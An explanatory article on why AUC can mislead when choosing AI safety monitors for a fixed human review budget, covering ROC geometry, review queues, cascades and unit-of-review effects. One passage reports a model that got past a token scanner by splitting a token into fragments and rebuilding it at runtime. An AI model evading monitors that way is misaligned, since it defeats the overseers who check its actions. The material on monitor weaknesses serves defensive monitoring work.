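# AUC and fixed human review budgets: choosing metrics for AI safety monitors

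## Monitors, thresholds and the review queue

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that gives a suspicion score to each piece of an AI system's traffic, such as conversations with users or the actions of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Companies that run large language models use monitors to find misuse, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack, and misbehaviour by the model itself, such as an agent leaking data. There is far too much traffic for people to read, so companies often use the scores to choose the small part that people will review. Researchers commonly grade monitors by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, a single number that summarises performance over every cut-off between suspicious and unsuspicious. But a review team with a fixed number of hours works at one cut-off, and AUC may not be a good guide to a monitor's performance there.

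### From score to verdict

The monitor scores an item, which can be a message, a conversation, an agent run or a whole account, and flags it if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. Flagged items join a queue for a reviewer, whose verdict decides what happens next. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a score from 1 to 10, which is the mean of several answers from the same monitor. In its set-up, the operator can tune the threshold to the number of false alarms that people have time to review. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a mixture of classifiers and human review that can end in a warning or the closure of an account. Some actions need no reviewer. For example, a classifier can trigger extra instructions that steer the model away from a harmful answer. Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring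 model misuse* assigns human reviewers to audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

What counts as an item affects both the false flag rate and which harms a monitor can detect. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a monitor that checks each call an agent makes for leaks. At a nominal rate of 5% false flags per call, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. The 5% determines the workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but the 59% matters more if a flag halts the agent. Some harms also show up only in larger units. Anthropic, on its Alignment Science Blog, describes a system that summarises single interactions and then summarises the summaries, which helps reveal harms such as click farms, where each conversation looks harmless on its own.

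Most monitors belong to one of three families. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that reads the text, with instructions on what to look for, and answers with a score. A guard model, such as Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard, is a language model fine-tuned to read a policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe"; the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes before producing its next word.

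Probes need little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. They used to be clearly less accurate than language-model monitors, but they can now be more accurate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters and compared it with a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test conversations and the text monitor caught 72.7%. Operators can also chain monitors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a probe over all traffic and passed only the suspicious exchanges to a second stage that used more compute.

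### A million conversations and a thousand reviews

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its staff can review 1,000. The base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is 1 in 10,000, and the review rate is 1 in 1,000. For a real service, public enforcement counts are a poor substitute for a measured base rate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, and the figure counts accounts rather than conversations.

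Now give the service a monitor with impressive-looking numbers. It flags 99% of the harmful conversations and only 1% of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Three rates come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags: 99 of 100, or 99%. Other names for it are true-positive rate, sensitivity and detection rate.
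- The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the monitor flags: 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 99 of 10,098, or just under 1%.

The reviewers are swamped. Each day brings them ten days' work, nearly all of it false alarms. If they picked 1,000 of the flags at random they would come across about ten harmful conversations, so a monitor with 99% recall would give the service a system that finds 10% of the harm. (They would do better to start with the highest scores, which amounts to raising the threshold until the flags fit the budget.)

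Computer security ran into this problem long before language models did. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The numbers are the same as in the table above, and so is the arithmetic. Writing *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

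$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *F* is tiny too. People tend to leave *b* out when they guess at the answer, which is why this mistake is called the "base-rate fallacy".

Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions that leave about ten records each, and one security officer who has other duties. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70% at that false-positive rate, precision falls only from 66% to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. This is why Axelsson calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. Axelsson also worries that an officer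 who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from studies of plant control rooms and nobody had tested it in intrusion detection.

Precision measured in a test also may not hold on live traffic, because it depends on the base rate of harm. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. Its precision was 24%, meaning that 24% of its flags were real leaks. With the same recall and false-positive rate on the million conversations, where harm is much rarer, it would flag 82 harmful conversations and about 55,000 benign ones, a precision of 0.15%.

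The 5% limit that Alfano and colleagues used would likewise allow up to 50,000 false flags a day. They chose their benign examples to be hard, however, so ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer, and they built the probe to trigger automatic intervention, with no human queue behind it. Much lower rates are possible. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. On a million items that comes to 500 flags against 3,800, and only the 500 would fit the budget. (In that system too, a flag means a refusal and not a review.)

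### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives a monitor one recall and one false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so both rates rise or stay the same. The ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection) plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The operating point is the point on the curve for the threshold in use.

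Ten conversations are enough to draw an ROC curve. Suppose a monitor has scored four harmful conversations and six benign ones. The table lists them from most to least suspicious, and each row gives the true and false positive rates for a threshold just below that row's score.

| Score | Label | Recall | False-positive rate | Benign items it outscores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | harmful | 25% | 0% | 6 |
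| 9.1 | benign | 25% | 17% | |
| 8.4 | harmful | 50% | 17% | 5 |
| 7.7 | harmful | 75% | 17% | 5 |
| 6.0 | benign | 75% | 33% | |
| 5.2 | harmful | 100% | 50% | 3½ |
| 5.2 | benign | 100% | 50% | |
| 3.8 | benign | 100% | 67% | |
| 2.5 | benign | 100% | 83% | |
| 1.3 | benign | 100% | 100% | |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing. Each harmful item flagged moves it up by a quarter, and each benign item flagged moves it right by a sixth. The two items that tie at 5.2 cross the threshold together, so the curve follows a slanted line there. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up to 100% recall before moving right, and the curve of a monitor that scored at random would stay near the diagonal.

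AUC is the area under this curve. You can compute it by adding the areas of six vertical strips, each 1/6 wide. Their average heights are 0.25, 0.75, 0.875, 1, 1 and 1, so the total area is 0.8125.

The other way to compute AUC, without the curve, is to compare every harmful item with every benign one, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the harmful item has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows the total for each harmful item. These add up to 6 + 5 + 5 + 3½ = 19½, and dividing by 24 again gives 0.8125. So AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item outscores a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful item outranks every benign one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

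Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this reading to radiologists, who had been using ROC curves without an intuitive account of what the area meant. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The abnormal scans' total was 2,642 points over 2,958 pairs, or 0.893 per pair, which equals the area under the ROC curve when it is drawn with straight line segments. This result holds for any distribution of scores. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

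Coarse scales do lower the measured area. When Hanley and McNeil fitted a smooth curve to the same ratings, the area was 0.911, and they attributed the difference to the five-step scale, which produces many ties. A monitor that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10 will also produce ties.

### Why AUC caught on, and what a budget changes

Machine learning researchers adopted AUC largely to replace accuracy, the share of items a classifier gets right. Accuracy is a bad measure when harm is rare, because a monitor that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate, while the monitor that swamped the reviewers is only 99% accurate. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, compared the two measures using six learning algorithms on six medical data sets, and recommended AUC when a single number has to summarize a classifier's performance.

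AUC is appealing partly because it needs no threshold. Accuracy, recall and precision all describe a single operating point, and two classifiers measured at one point each can be hard to compare. One may catch more harm but also raise more false alarms, and a single point doesn't show how much recall a slightly different threshold would add. The choice of threshold also depends on how serious each kind of error is, which Bradley notes is rarely known, and AUC lets researchers postpone that choice.

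AUC also stays the same when the base rate changes, because it only ever compares a harmful item with a benign one. That suits people who test monitors. Misuse is rare in the world and common in benchmarks: in the main set of multi-step attacks that Pramod and colleagues built, 582 of 1,165 conversations are harmful. Precision on such a set would be far too flattering for live traffic, whereas AUC can carry over, provided that the harmful and benign items in the test resemble the real ones. (Recall and the false-positive rate at a given threshold carry over on the same condition, so AUC has no monopoly here.)

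The argument for AUC is a good one when the threshold has not yet been chosen, but it was developed on data where positives were common. In each of Bradley's six data sets, at least a quarter of the cases were positive, which is at least 2,500 times the base rate in the running example.

For a team with 1,000 reviews a day, however, the budget largely determines the threshold. That threshold lies at the far left of the ROC curve, where the false-positive rate is at most about 0.1%, and recall there determines how many of the 100 harmful conversations the team will read. The rest of the curve covers thresholds that would flag more conversations than the team can review, but it still counts towards AUC.

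Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. In the running example, an AUC of 0.95 would mean that about 50,000 benign conversations outscore a harmful one on average. A monitor with that average could put most of the harmful conversations at the very top of the list, or none of them. Could choosing the monitor with the higher AUC therefore lead a team to find less harm within its 1,000 reviews, and does this happen often enough with real monitors to matter?

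## Turning review capacity into an operating point

Before a team can compare monitors within its budget, it has to work out where the budget falls on the ROC curve. Suppose *N* items arrive and staff can review *K* of them. With base rate *b*, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F* as before, the monitor flags *bRN* harmful items and (1 − *b*)*FN* benign ones. If every flag takes one review, then

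$$K = N\,[\,bR + (1-b)F\,]$$

Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses the same constraint, with "at most" in place of "equals", to choose the best possible set of cases for a workforce that can process a fixed number.

### The budget as a line

On the ROC plot this equation is a straight line:

$$F = \frac{K/N - bR}{1-b}$$

In the running example, with 1,000 reviews for a million conversations, the line meets the bottom of the plot at a false-positive rate of 0.100% and the top at 0.090%, so it is nearly vertical, with a very slight lean to the left. Every point to the right of it requires more than 1,000 reviews. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, so the team should lower it until the monitor reaches the operating point, where its curve crosses the line.

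Because the line is so steep, the false-positive rate *F* at the crossing is close to the review rate, here 0.1%. Benign items make up a share (1 − precision) of the reviews, so *F* equals the review rate times (1 − precision), divided by (1 − *b*). With 100 harmful conversations and 1,000 reviews, precision cannot exceed 10%, so *F* is at most about a tenth below the review rate.

The review rate is a poor approximation of the false-positive rate when harmful conversations are common relative to the number of reviews. If 1,000 of the million conversations were harmful and the monitor caught 80% of them within a budget of 1,000 reviews, only 200 reviews would go to benign conversations. The false-positive rate would be about 0.02%, a fifth of the review rate. If harmful conversations outnumber reviews, some will go unreviewed even with a perfect monitor.

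Benchmarks usually contain a large share of harmful items. In the main set of multi-step attacks from Pramod and colleagues, about half of the 1,165 conversations are harmful. Reviewing the top 10% of that set would find at most 20% of the harmful conversations, while a 10% false-positive rate would allow all of them to be flagged, along with 58 benign ones. On a balanced test set, capping the false-positive rate therefore imitates a small review budget better than capping the share of items flagged.

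Some monitors also have no threshold that comes close to matching the review budget, because too many items tie at the top score. Pramod and colleagues built one monitor that gave its highest possible score to about a quarter of the benign conversations, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate down to even 10%. Picking at random among the ties keeps the workload within budget, but it can miss most of the harmful items that received the top score. Suppose 80 harmful and 19,920 benign conversations all score 10 out of 10. A random 1,000 would include about four harmful ones.

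Ties can also leave reviews unused. When Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 1% of 3,846 benign validation runs, their probe flagged 38, the most the limit allowed. The text monitor built on Kimi K3, which scored in whole numbers, flagged 23, because the next threshold down would have flagged more than 38.

### A number, a rate and a false-positive rate

A team might describe its budget as 1,000 reviews a day, a review rate of 0.1%, or a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. These are nearly equivalent on an ordinary day but can differ greatly on an unusual one. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of the 100 harmful conversations and flags 940 benign ones, and any new traffic gets scores like the old.

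| What the team holds fixed | Traffic doubles, with the same share of harm | Harmful conversations rise from 100 to 2,000 in the same traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reviews a day | 1,000 reviews; false-positive rate falls to about 0.05% | 1,000 reviews; recall is at most 50% |
| Review rate of 0.1% | 2,000 reviews | 1,000 reviews; recall is at most 50% |
| False-positive rate of 0.094% | 2,000 reviews | About 2,140 reviews; recall stays at 60% |

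Staffing normally fixes the number of cases a team can review, rather than the proportion. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, treat screening with limited resources as a fixed proportion, but they note that this assumes a known population size. The difference can affect which monitor to buy. Provost and Fawcett point out that if the number of cases changes while the workforce stays the same, the capacity line moves, and a different classifier may be best on the new line. A team that can review 0.1% of its traffic now, and expects traffic to double next year with the same staff, should compare monitors at both 0.1% and 0.05%.

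A false-positive rate is the easiest of the three to set in testing. Pramod and colleagues state their budget this way because an operator can choose the threshold from benign traffic alone, without knowing how common misuse is. But the same threshold can give different rates on different benign traffic. Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 5% of their benign validation runs. Those thresholds flagged 6.9% of the benign test runs from deployment data, but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. On a million benign sessions, those rates would produce 69,000 and 5,600 reviews, so a team has to count flags on its own traffic before it can turn a published false-positive rate into a workload.

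### Daily batches and live streams

A team that works in daily batches doesn't need to choose a threshold. It can sort yesterday's conversations by score and read the top 1,000, which always uses the budget exactly. One drawback is that whether reviewers see a conversation depends on how many others in the batch score higher. In an example from Hand and Anagnostopoulos, an item with an estimated probability of 0.91 of belonging to the target class may or may not be selected for this reason. Another drawback is delay, since a harmful conversation from just after midnight waits almost a day.

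On a live stream, the operator sets a threshold in advance, and the monitor flags each item as soon as its score crosses that threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares statistical methods for doing this and finds that a single fixed, calibrated threshold is simple and effective, although its performance is limited by the quality of the monitor's scores.

The drawback of speed is that the number of flags varies. If each of a million daily conversations independently had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the daily total would average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 32, and one day in twenty would fall outside roughly 940 to 1,060. That variation would be manageable, but real totals will vary more because conversations are not independent (one user may send the same odd request hundreds of times) and scores drift as users and models change. A live queue therefore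 needs spare review capacity or a rule for which flags to drop when it overflows.

Smaller batches can miss harmful conversations that arrive close together. Spreading 1,000 reviews evenly over the day gives about 21 every half-hour. If all 100 harmful conversations arrived in the same half-hour, reviewers would see at most 21 of them even with a perfect monitor, whereas with a daily batch they would see all 100.

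### Count what reviewers open

In the budget equation, *N* has to be counted in the units that reviewers read. A team with 100 staff hours a day can read 1,000 conversations at six minutes each, but only 200 agent runs at half an hour each. If a flag means that someone reads the whole run, *N* is the number of runs, even if the monitor scores every message or tool call.

Reports of monitors often give false-positive rates for something smaller. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each step of a benign run with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. A step escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* steps escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that the run gets at least one flag is

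$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a false-positive rate of 5% per step becomes a rate per run of 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. At very low rates, a run of *n* steps multiplies the per-step rate by almost exactly *n*. On a million ten-step runs, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of steps would therefore flag about 10,000 runs, even though 0.1% matches the running example's review rate. To stay within 1,000 reviews, it would need a rate of about 0.01% per step.

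Steps in the same run are rarely independent, though. Gao notes that without independence, the rate for the run can be anywhere from *p* to *np* (capped at 100%). It equals *p* when the monitor flags either every step of a run or none, and *np* when no run gets more than one false flag.

In practice, false flags seem to cluster. At the thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate, the probe that Alfano and colleagues trained flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign test runs and 5.44% of the runs, a rate about seven times as high. Test runs averaged about 19 scored chunks. If flags were independent, about 14% of runs that long would have had at least one, so the false flags were probably concentrated in a few runs, although the benign runs may also have been shorter than average.

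The opposite error also appears in the same test. Over all benign chunks, including those inside harmful runs, the probe's false-positive rate was 10.8%, twice its rate for runs. In harmful runs, it flagged 21% of the chunks labeled benign. The researchers read some of these, and many did appear to contain harmful content. For someone who reads whole runs, these flags are hardly false alarms, because they point to a run that deserves review.

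The choice of unit can change which monitor seems worth having. The probe's lead of about 20 points in recall over the Kimi K3 text monitor was for chunks. For whole runs at the same thresholds, the lead was only 1.5 points, with the probe catching 94.1% and the text monitor 92.6%. At the stricter thresholds, set to flag 1% of benign validation runs, the probe caught 80.2% and the text monitor 64.9%. This last comparison, rather than the one for chunks, gives a team that reviews whole runs on a tight budget good reason to prefer the probe.

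Some harm shows up only in the larger unit, as with the click farms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that encountered a scanner for authentication tokens during internal use. The model split a token into two fragments and rebuilt it while its program was running, so that the token never appeared in one piece. Each step could look acceptable on its own. After incidents like this, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole run.

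### Cascades

Many developers chain monitors in a cascade, so that a stronger monitor that needs more compute runs only on what a lighter one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object detector whose first layer used little compute and quickly rejected most of the negatives.

The first stage's false alarms use computing time but no staff time, so many more of them are acceptable. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and an earlier version passed on about 10%. According to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini passes about 8% to a language model, and the pair is more accurate than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If people review only the last stage's output, only that stage has to meet the human review budget.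 The first stage needs high recall at a false-positive rate of 5% or 10%, so the part of the ROC curve that matters for it is much further to the right than for a stage whose output people review.

If the two stages make independent errors, their combined recall is the product of their recalls, and their combined false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates (*Agentic Security*, 2026). For example, if the first stage has 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and the second has 95% and 1%, together they have about 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. On the million conversations, they would flag about 1,000 benign conversations and 90 harmful ones, slightly over budget.

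However, two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, so the second stage removes fewer of the first stage's false alarms. In the worst case, the first stage also flags every benign conversation that the second stage flags. The false-positive rate would then be 1%, and reviewers would again receive ten times as many conversations as their budget allows. This is a reason to mix types of monitor. On jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned language model were less correlated than those of two fine-tuned language models. Combining the probe with a language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models.

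A first stage can also discard harmful inputs that later stages would have caught. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests this on web requests, using a lightweight filter that passes the top 20% of traffic to a model called Jev. Each cascade's threshold is set so that it escalates 5% of benign requests overall. On one family of attacks held out of training, Jev alone escalated 99%. The cascade escalated 19% with a simple word-fragment model as the filter and 79% with a small neural network. With a filter built from hand-written rules, it escalated 97% of that family but only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of those a score of zero. A team should therefore measure recall for the whole cascade at the human budget, not for its best stage.

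It may also be worth spending more on the automatic stages. According to *Escalate or Close*, if the slower stage examines 0.1% of benign traffic, it costs more in total than the fast stage once one examination costs more than 1,000 fast calls. A thousand calls to Jev cost about three cents, and a person's time costs far more, so at this review rate even a much more expensive monitor would be cheap compared with the reviewers.

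### When a flag blocks instead

If a flag stops the model's answer automatically, the limit is how many benign users the company is willing to obstruct. A service with twice the traffic can refuse twice as many queries without refusing any one user more often, so it makes sense to set this budget as a rate. Cunningham and colleagues say that their previous system's refusal rate and computing demands had limited its use in production. At the new system's refusal rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 20 queries a day would be refused about once every 100 days if refusals were spread evenly across users.

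Timing also matters more for blocking than for review. Of 2,828 harmful runs in the test by Alfano and colleagues, the probe flagged 2,660 at some point. A reviewer who reads finished runs could use all of those flags. But in 795 of those runs, the first flag came after the first harmful chunk, which may be too late to prevent anything. The same monitor at the same threshold can therefore have lower recall for blocking than for review.

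Some arrangements fall in between. The monitor that OpenAI added for long runs can pause a session and ask the user to look, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users therefore review their own sessions, so a central team's capacity doesn't limit how much gets reviewed. False alarms still disrupt users' work, and OpenAI has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

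### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's coding agents offers a rare look at how much a developer sends to human reviewers. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each interaction, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end and assigns it a category and severity. The monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security teams, and many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

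That implies a review rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is six or seven reviews a day. The estimate is rough because it leaves out any milder cases that people also read, and it divides conversations by runs, which may not be the same unit.

This number seems to depend on the severity of cases rather than on staff capacity. IT Brief UK describes escalation in terms of how serious a case looks and mentions no cap on reviews, and six or seven cases a day would hardly fill two teams' time. OpenAI may still have considered workload when it decided what counts as moderate. With a severity rule, the operator uses the budget equation in reverse, choosing the threshold first and letting it determine the number of reviews, so a surge in real misbehaviour would lengthen the queue.

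Nobody can place this monitor exactly on an ROC curve because its recall is unknown. It flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The false-positive rate for these alerts is easier to bound. It would be about 0.01% at most even if all 1,000 had been false, so the operating point lies within the first ten-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis.

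## What AUC averages over, and when it ranks monitors wrongly

A small review budget puts the operating point at the far left of the ROC curve. AUC averages the true positive rate evenly over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so the narrow range a small budget can reach counts only in proportion to its width. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) repeats the usual description, that AUC "weights all thresholds equally". This is slightly wrong, because equal steps in threshold don't generally produce equal steps in false positive rate.

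### Equal widths of false-positive rate

AUC is the average height of the ROC curve over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) has this as a formula:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{ROC}(u)\,du = E[\text{ROC}(U)]$$

Here ROC(*u*) is the recall at false-positive rate *u*, and *U* is a false-positive rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. AUC therefore gives equal weight to equal ranges of false-positive rate, but not to equal ranges of score. In the earlier example with ten conversations, lowering the threshold from just below 9.1 to just below 7.7 flags two more harmful conversations and no more benign ones, so the false-positive rate doesn't change and the step adds no area. Lowering it past the benign conversation at 6.0 covers a sixth of the false-positive-rate axis.

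AUC does not weight thresholds equally. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) analyses a measure that does. If the scores are probabilities, the operator picks a threshold at random from the whole scale, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between an item's score and its true label of 0 or 1. Stretching part of the score scale changes this error but not AUC.

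False-positive rates up to 0.1% take up a thousandth of the axis, and recall cannot exceed 1, so this range contributes at most 0.001 to a monitor's AUC, even if the monitor finds all of the harm at those rates.

High recall at very low false-positive rates keeps recall high along the rest of the ROC curve, because recall never falls as the threshold drops. A monitor that finds 90% of the harm at a 0.1% false-positive rate must therefore have an AUC of at least about 0.9. But a high AUC guarantees very little about recall at such low false-positive rates. Suppose 1,000 of one million benign conversations outscore all 100 harmful ones, and the harmful ones outscore the rest. The AUC is 0.999, but a team that reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations finds none of the harmful ones.

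The general rule follows from the same geometry. If recall is *R* at false-positive rate *F*, the curve is no higher than *R* up to *F* and no higher than 1 after it, so AUC is at most *RF* + (1 − *F*). Rearranging gives

$$R \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{F}$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an AUC of 0.999 or less does not guarantee any recall, and an AUC of 0.9995 guarantees only 50%. By contrast, a monitor that ranks 50 of the 100 harmful conversations above all the benign ones and scatters the other 50 at random among them has an AUC of only about 0.75, but the team using it finds at least 50 harmful conversations.

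### Monitors A and B

Those cases are extreme, but AUC can also rank monitors wrongly when their scores are ordinary. Suppose two monitors, A and B, both give benign conversations normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Monitor A's scores for harmful conversations have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Monitor B's have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, so they are higher on average but more spread out.

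To get the AUC, take the score of a random harmful conversation minus the score of a random benign one. For A this difference is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1, and for B it has mean 3 and variance 4 + 1. AUC is the chance that the difference is positive. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\text{AUC}_A = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.921, \qquad \text{AUC}_B = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx 0.910$$

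So A has the higher AUC. But a threshold of 3.09, which 0.1% of benign scores exceed, is 1.09 standard deviations above A's average harmful score, and only 14% of A's harmful scores exceed it. The same threshold is just 0.05 standard deviations above B's average harmful score, and 48% of B's harmful scores exceed it. With 1,000 reviews for a million conversations, the team would find about 14 of the 100 harmful conversations with A and about 48 with B.

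| False-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged, per million | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 14% | 48% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 64% | 75% |
| 15.9% | 159,000 | 84% | 84% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 93% | 89% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 98% | 93% |

Both monitors' benign scores have the same distribution, so the same threshold gives them the same false-positive rate. The curves cross at the threshold *t* where their recall is also equal, which is the same number of standard deviations from each monitor's harmful average: *t* − 2 = (*t* − 3)/2, so *t* = 1. About 15.9% of benign scores are above 1. A has higher recall at false-positive rates above 15.9%, but the team would need about 159,000 reviews a day to reach that rate.

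The area between the curves to the left of the crossing, where B leads, is about 0.015. A's lead to the right is small but extends over 84% of the axis, so its area is larger, about 0.026. A's AUC is therefore 0.011 higher. B's lead at false-positive rates up to 0.1% adds only about 0.0003 to its AUC, even though it means finding 34 more harmful conversations every day.

A monitor might have scores like B's if some misuse is blatant and some is well disguised. About 7% of B's harmful conversations score below the average benign one, compared with 2% of A's. These low scores remove a lot of the area under B's curve on the right of the plot, but they don't affect how much misuse the team catches, because 1,000 reviews would fall far short of reaching those conversations with either monitor.

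### Every review rate from 0 to 100%

A team knows what share of its traffic it can review more directly than it knows its false-positive rate, and AUC is also an average over that share. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, proves that

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{average of } (R - F)$$

when the share of items acted on is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The difference *R* − *F*, known as the Youden index, measures the advantage over picking conversations at random, which would find the same share of the harmful ones as of the benign ones.

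The proof can be short if no scores tie. Pick one conversation at random from all the traffic and set the threshold at its score. Every place in the ranking is equally likely, so every review rate is too. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the expected rates in each case:

- If the chosen conversation is harmful, half of the harmful conversations outscore it on average, so expected recall is ½. A random benign conversation outscores it with probability 1 − AUC, which is the expected false-positive rate. The difference is AUC − ½.
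- If the chosen conversation is benign, expected recall is AUC and the expected false-positive rate is ½. The difference is again AUC − ½.

Both cases give the same answer, so the base rate doesn't matter.

For a list of *n* items with no ties, write *J*ₖ for the value of *R* − *F* when the team reviews the top *k*. The formula becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{n}\,(J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_{n-1})$$

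A million conversations give 999,999 terms, one for each possible budget. The term for the team's budget of 1,000 reviews has the same weight as the term for a budget of 999,000.

Baranovski illustrates this with a lender and ten loan applicants, five of whom will repay. Two models rank the applicants, and the lender approves the top *k*. The models are called "first" and "second" here because they are unrelated to monitors A and B. The table gives the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved.

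| Loans approved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The rows add up to 3.0 and 2.2, so the AUCs are 0.80 and 0.72. But if the lender has money for only three loans, the second model's top three all repay, while the first model's top three include one defaulter. The first model has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better further down the list, where this lender makes no loans.

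The result has forerunners. Adeodato and Melo (2016), in *On the equivalence between Kolmogorov-Smirnov and ROC curve metrics for binary classification*, proved that AUC is 0.5 plus the area under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov curve, and Baranovski points out that this is the same average. An earlier version, in terms of recall alone, appears in Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*. If every review rate is equally likely, average recall is

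$$\tfrac{b}{2} + (1-b)\,\text{AUC}$$

where *b* is the base rate. When harm is as rare as 1 in 10,000, this is almost exactly AUC. Monitor A's AUC of 0.921 therefore means that a team would find 92% of the harm on average if its review rate were a random number between 0 and 100%. Such a team would review half a million conversations on an average day.

### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand's main criticism of AUC is different, and it concerns the costs of mistakes. It goes as follows:

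1. A missed harmful item has some cost, and so does a false flag. Scale the two costs, *C*ₘ for a miss and *C*_f for a false flag, so that they add up to 1. The average loss per item at a given threshold is then *bC*ₘ(1 − *R*) + (1 − *b*)*C*_f*F*.
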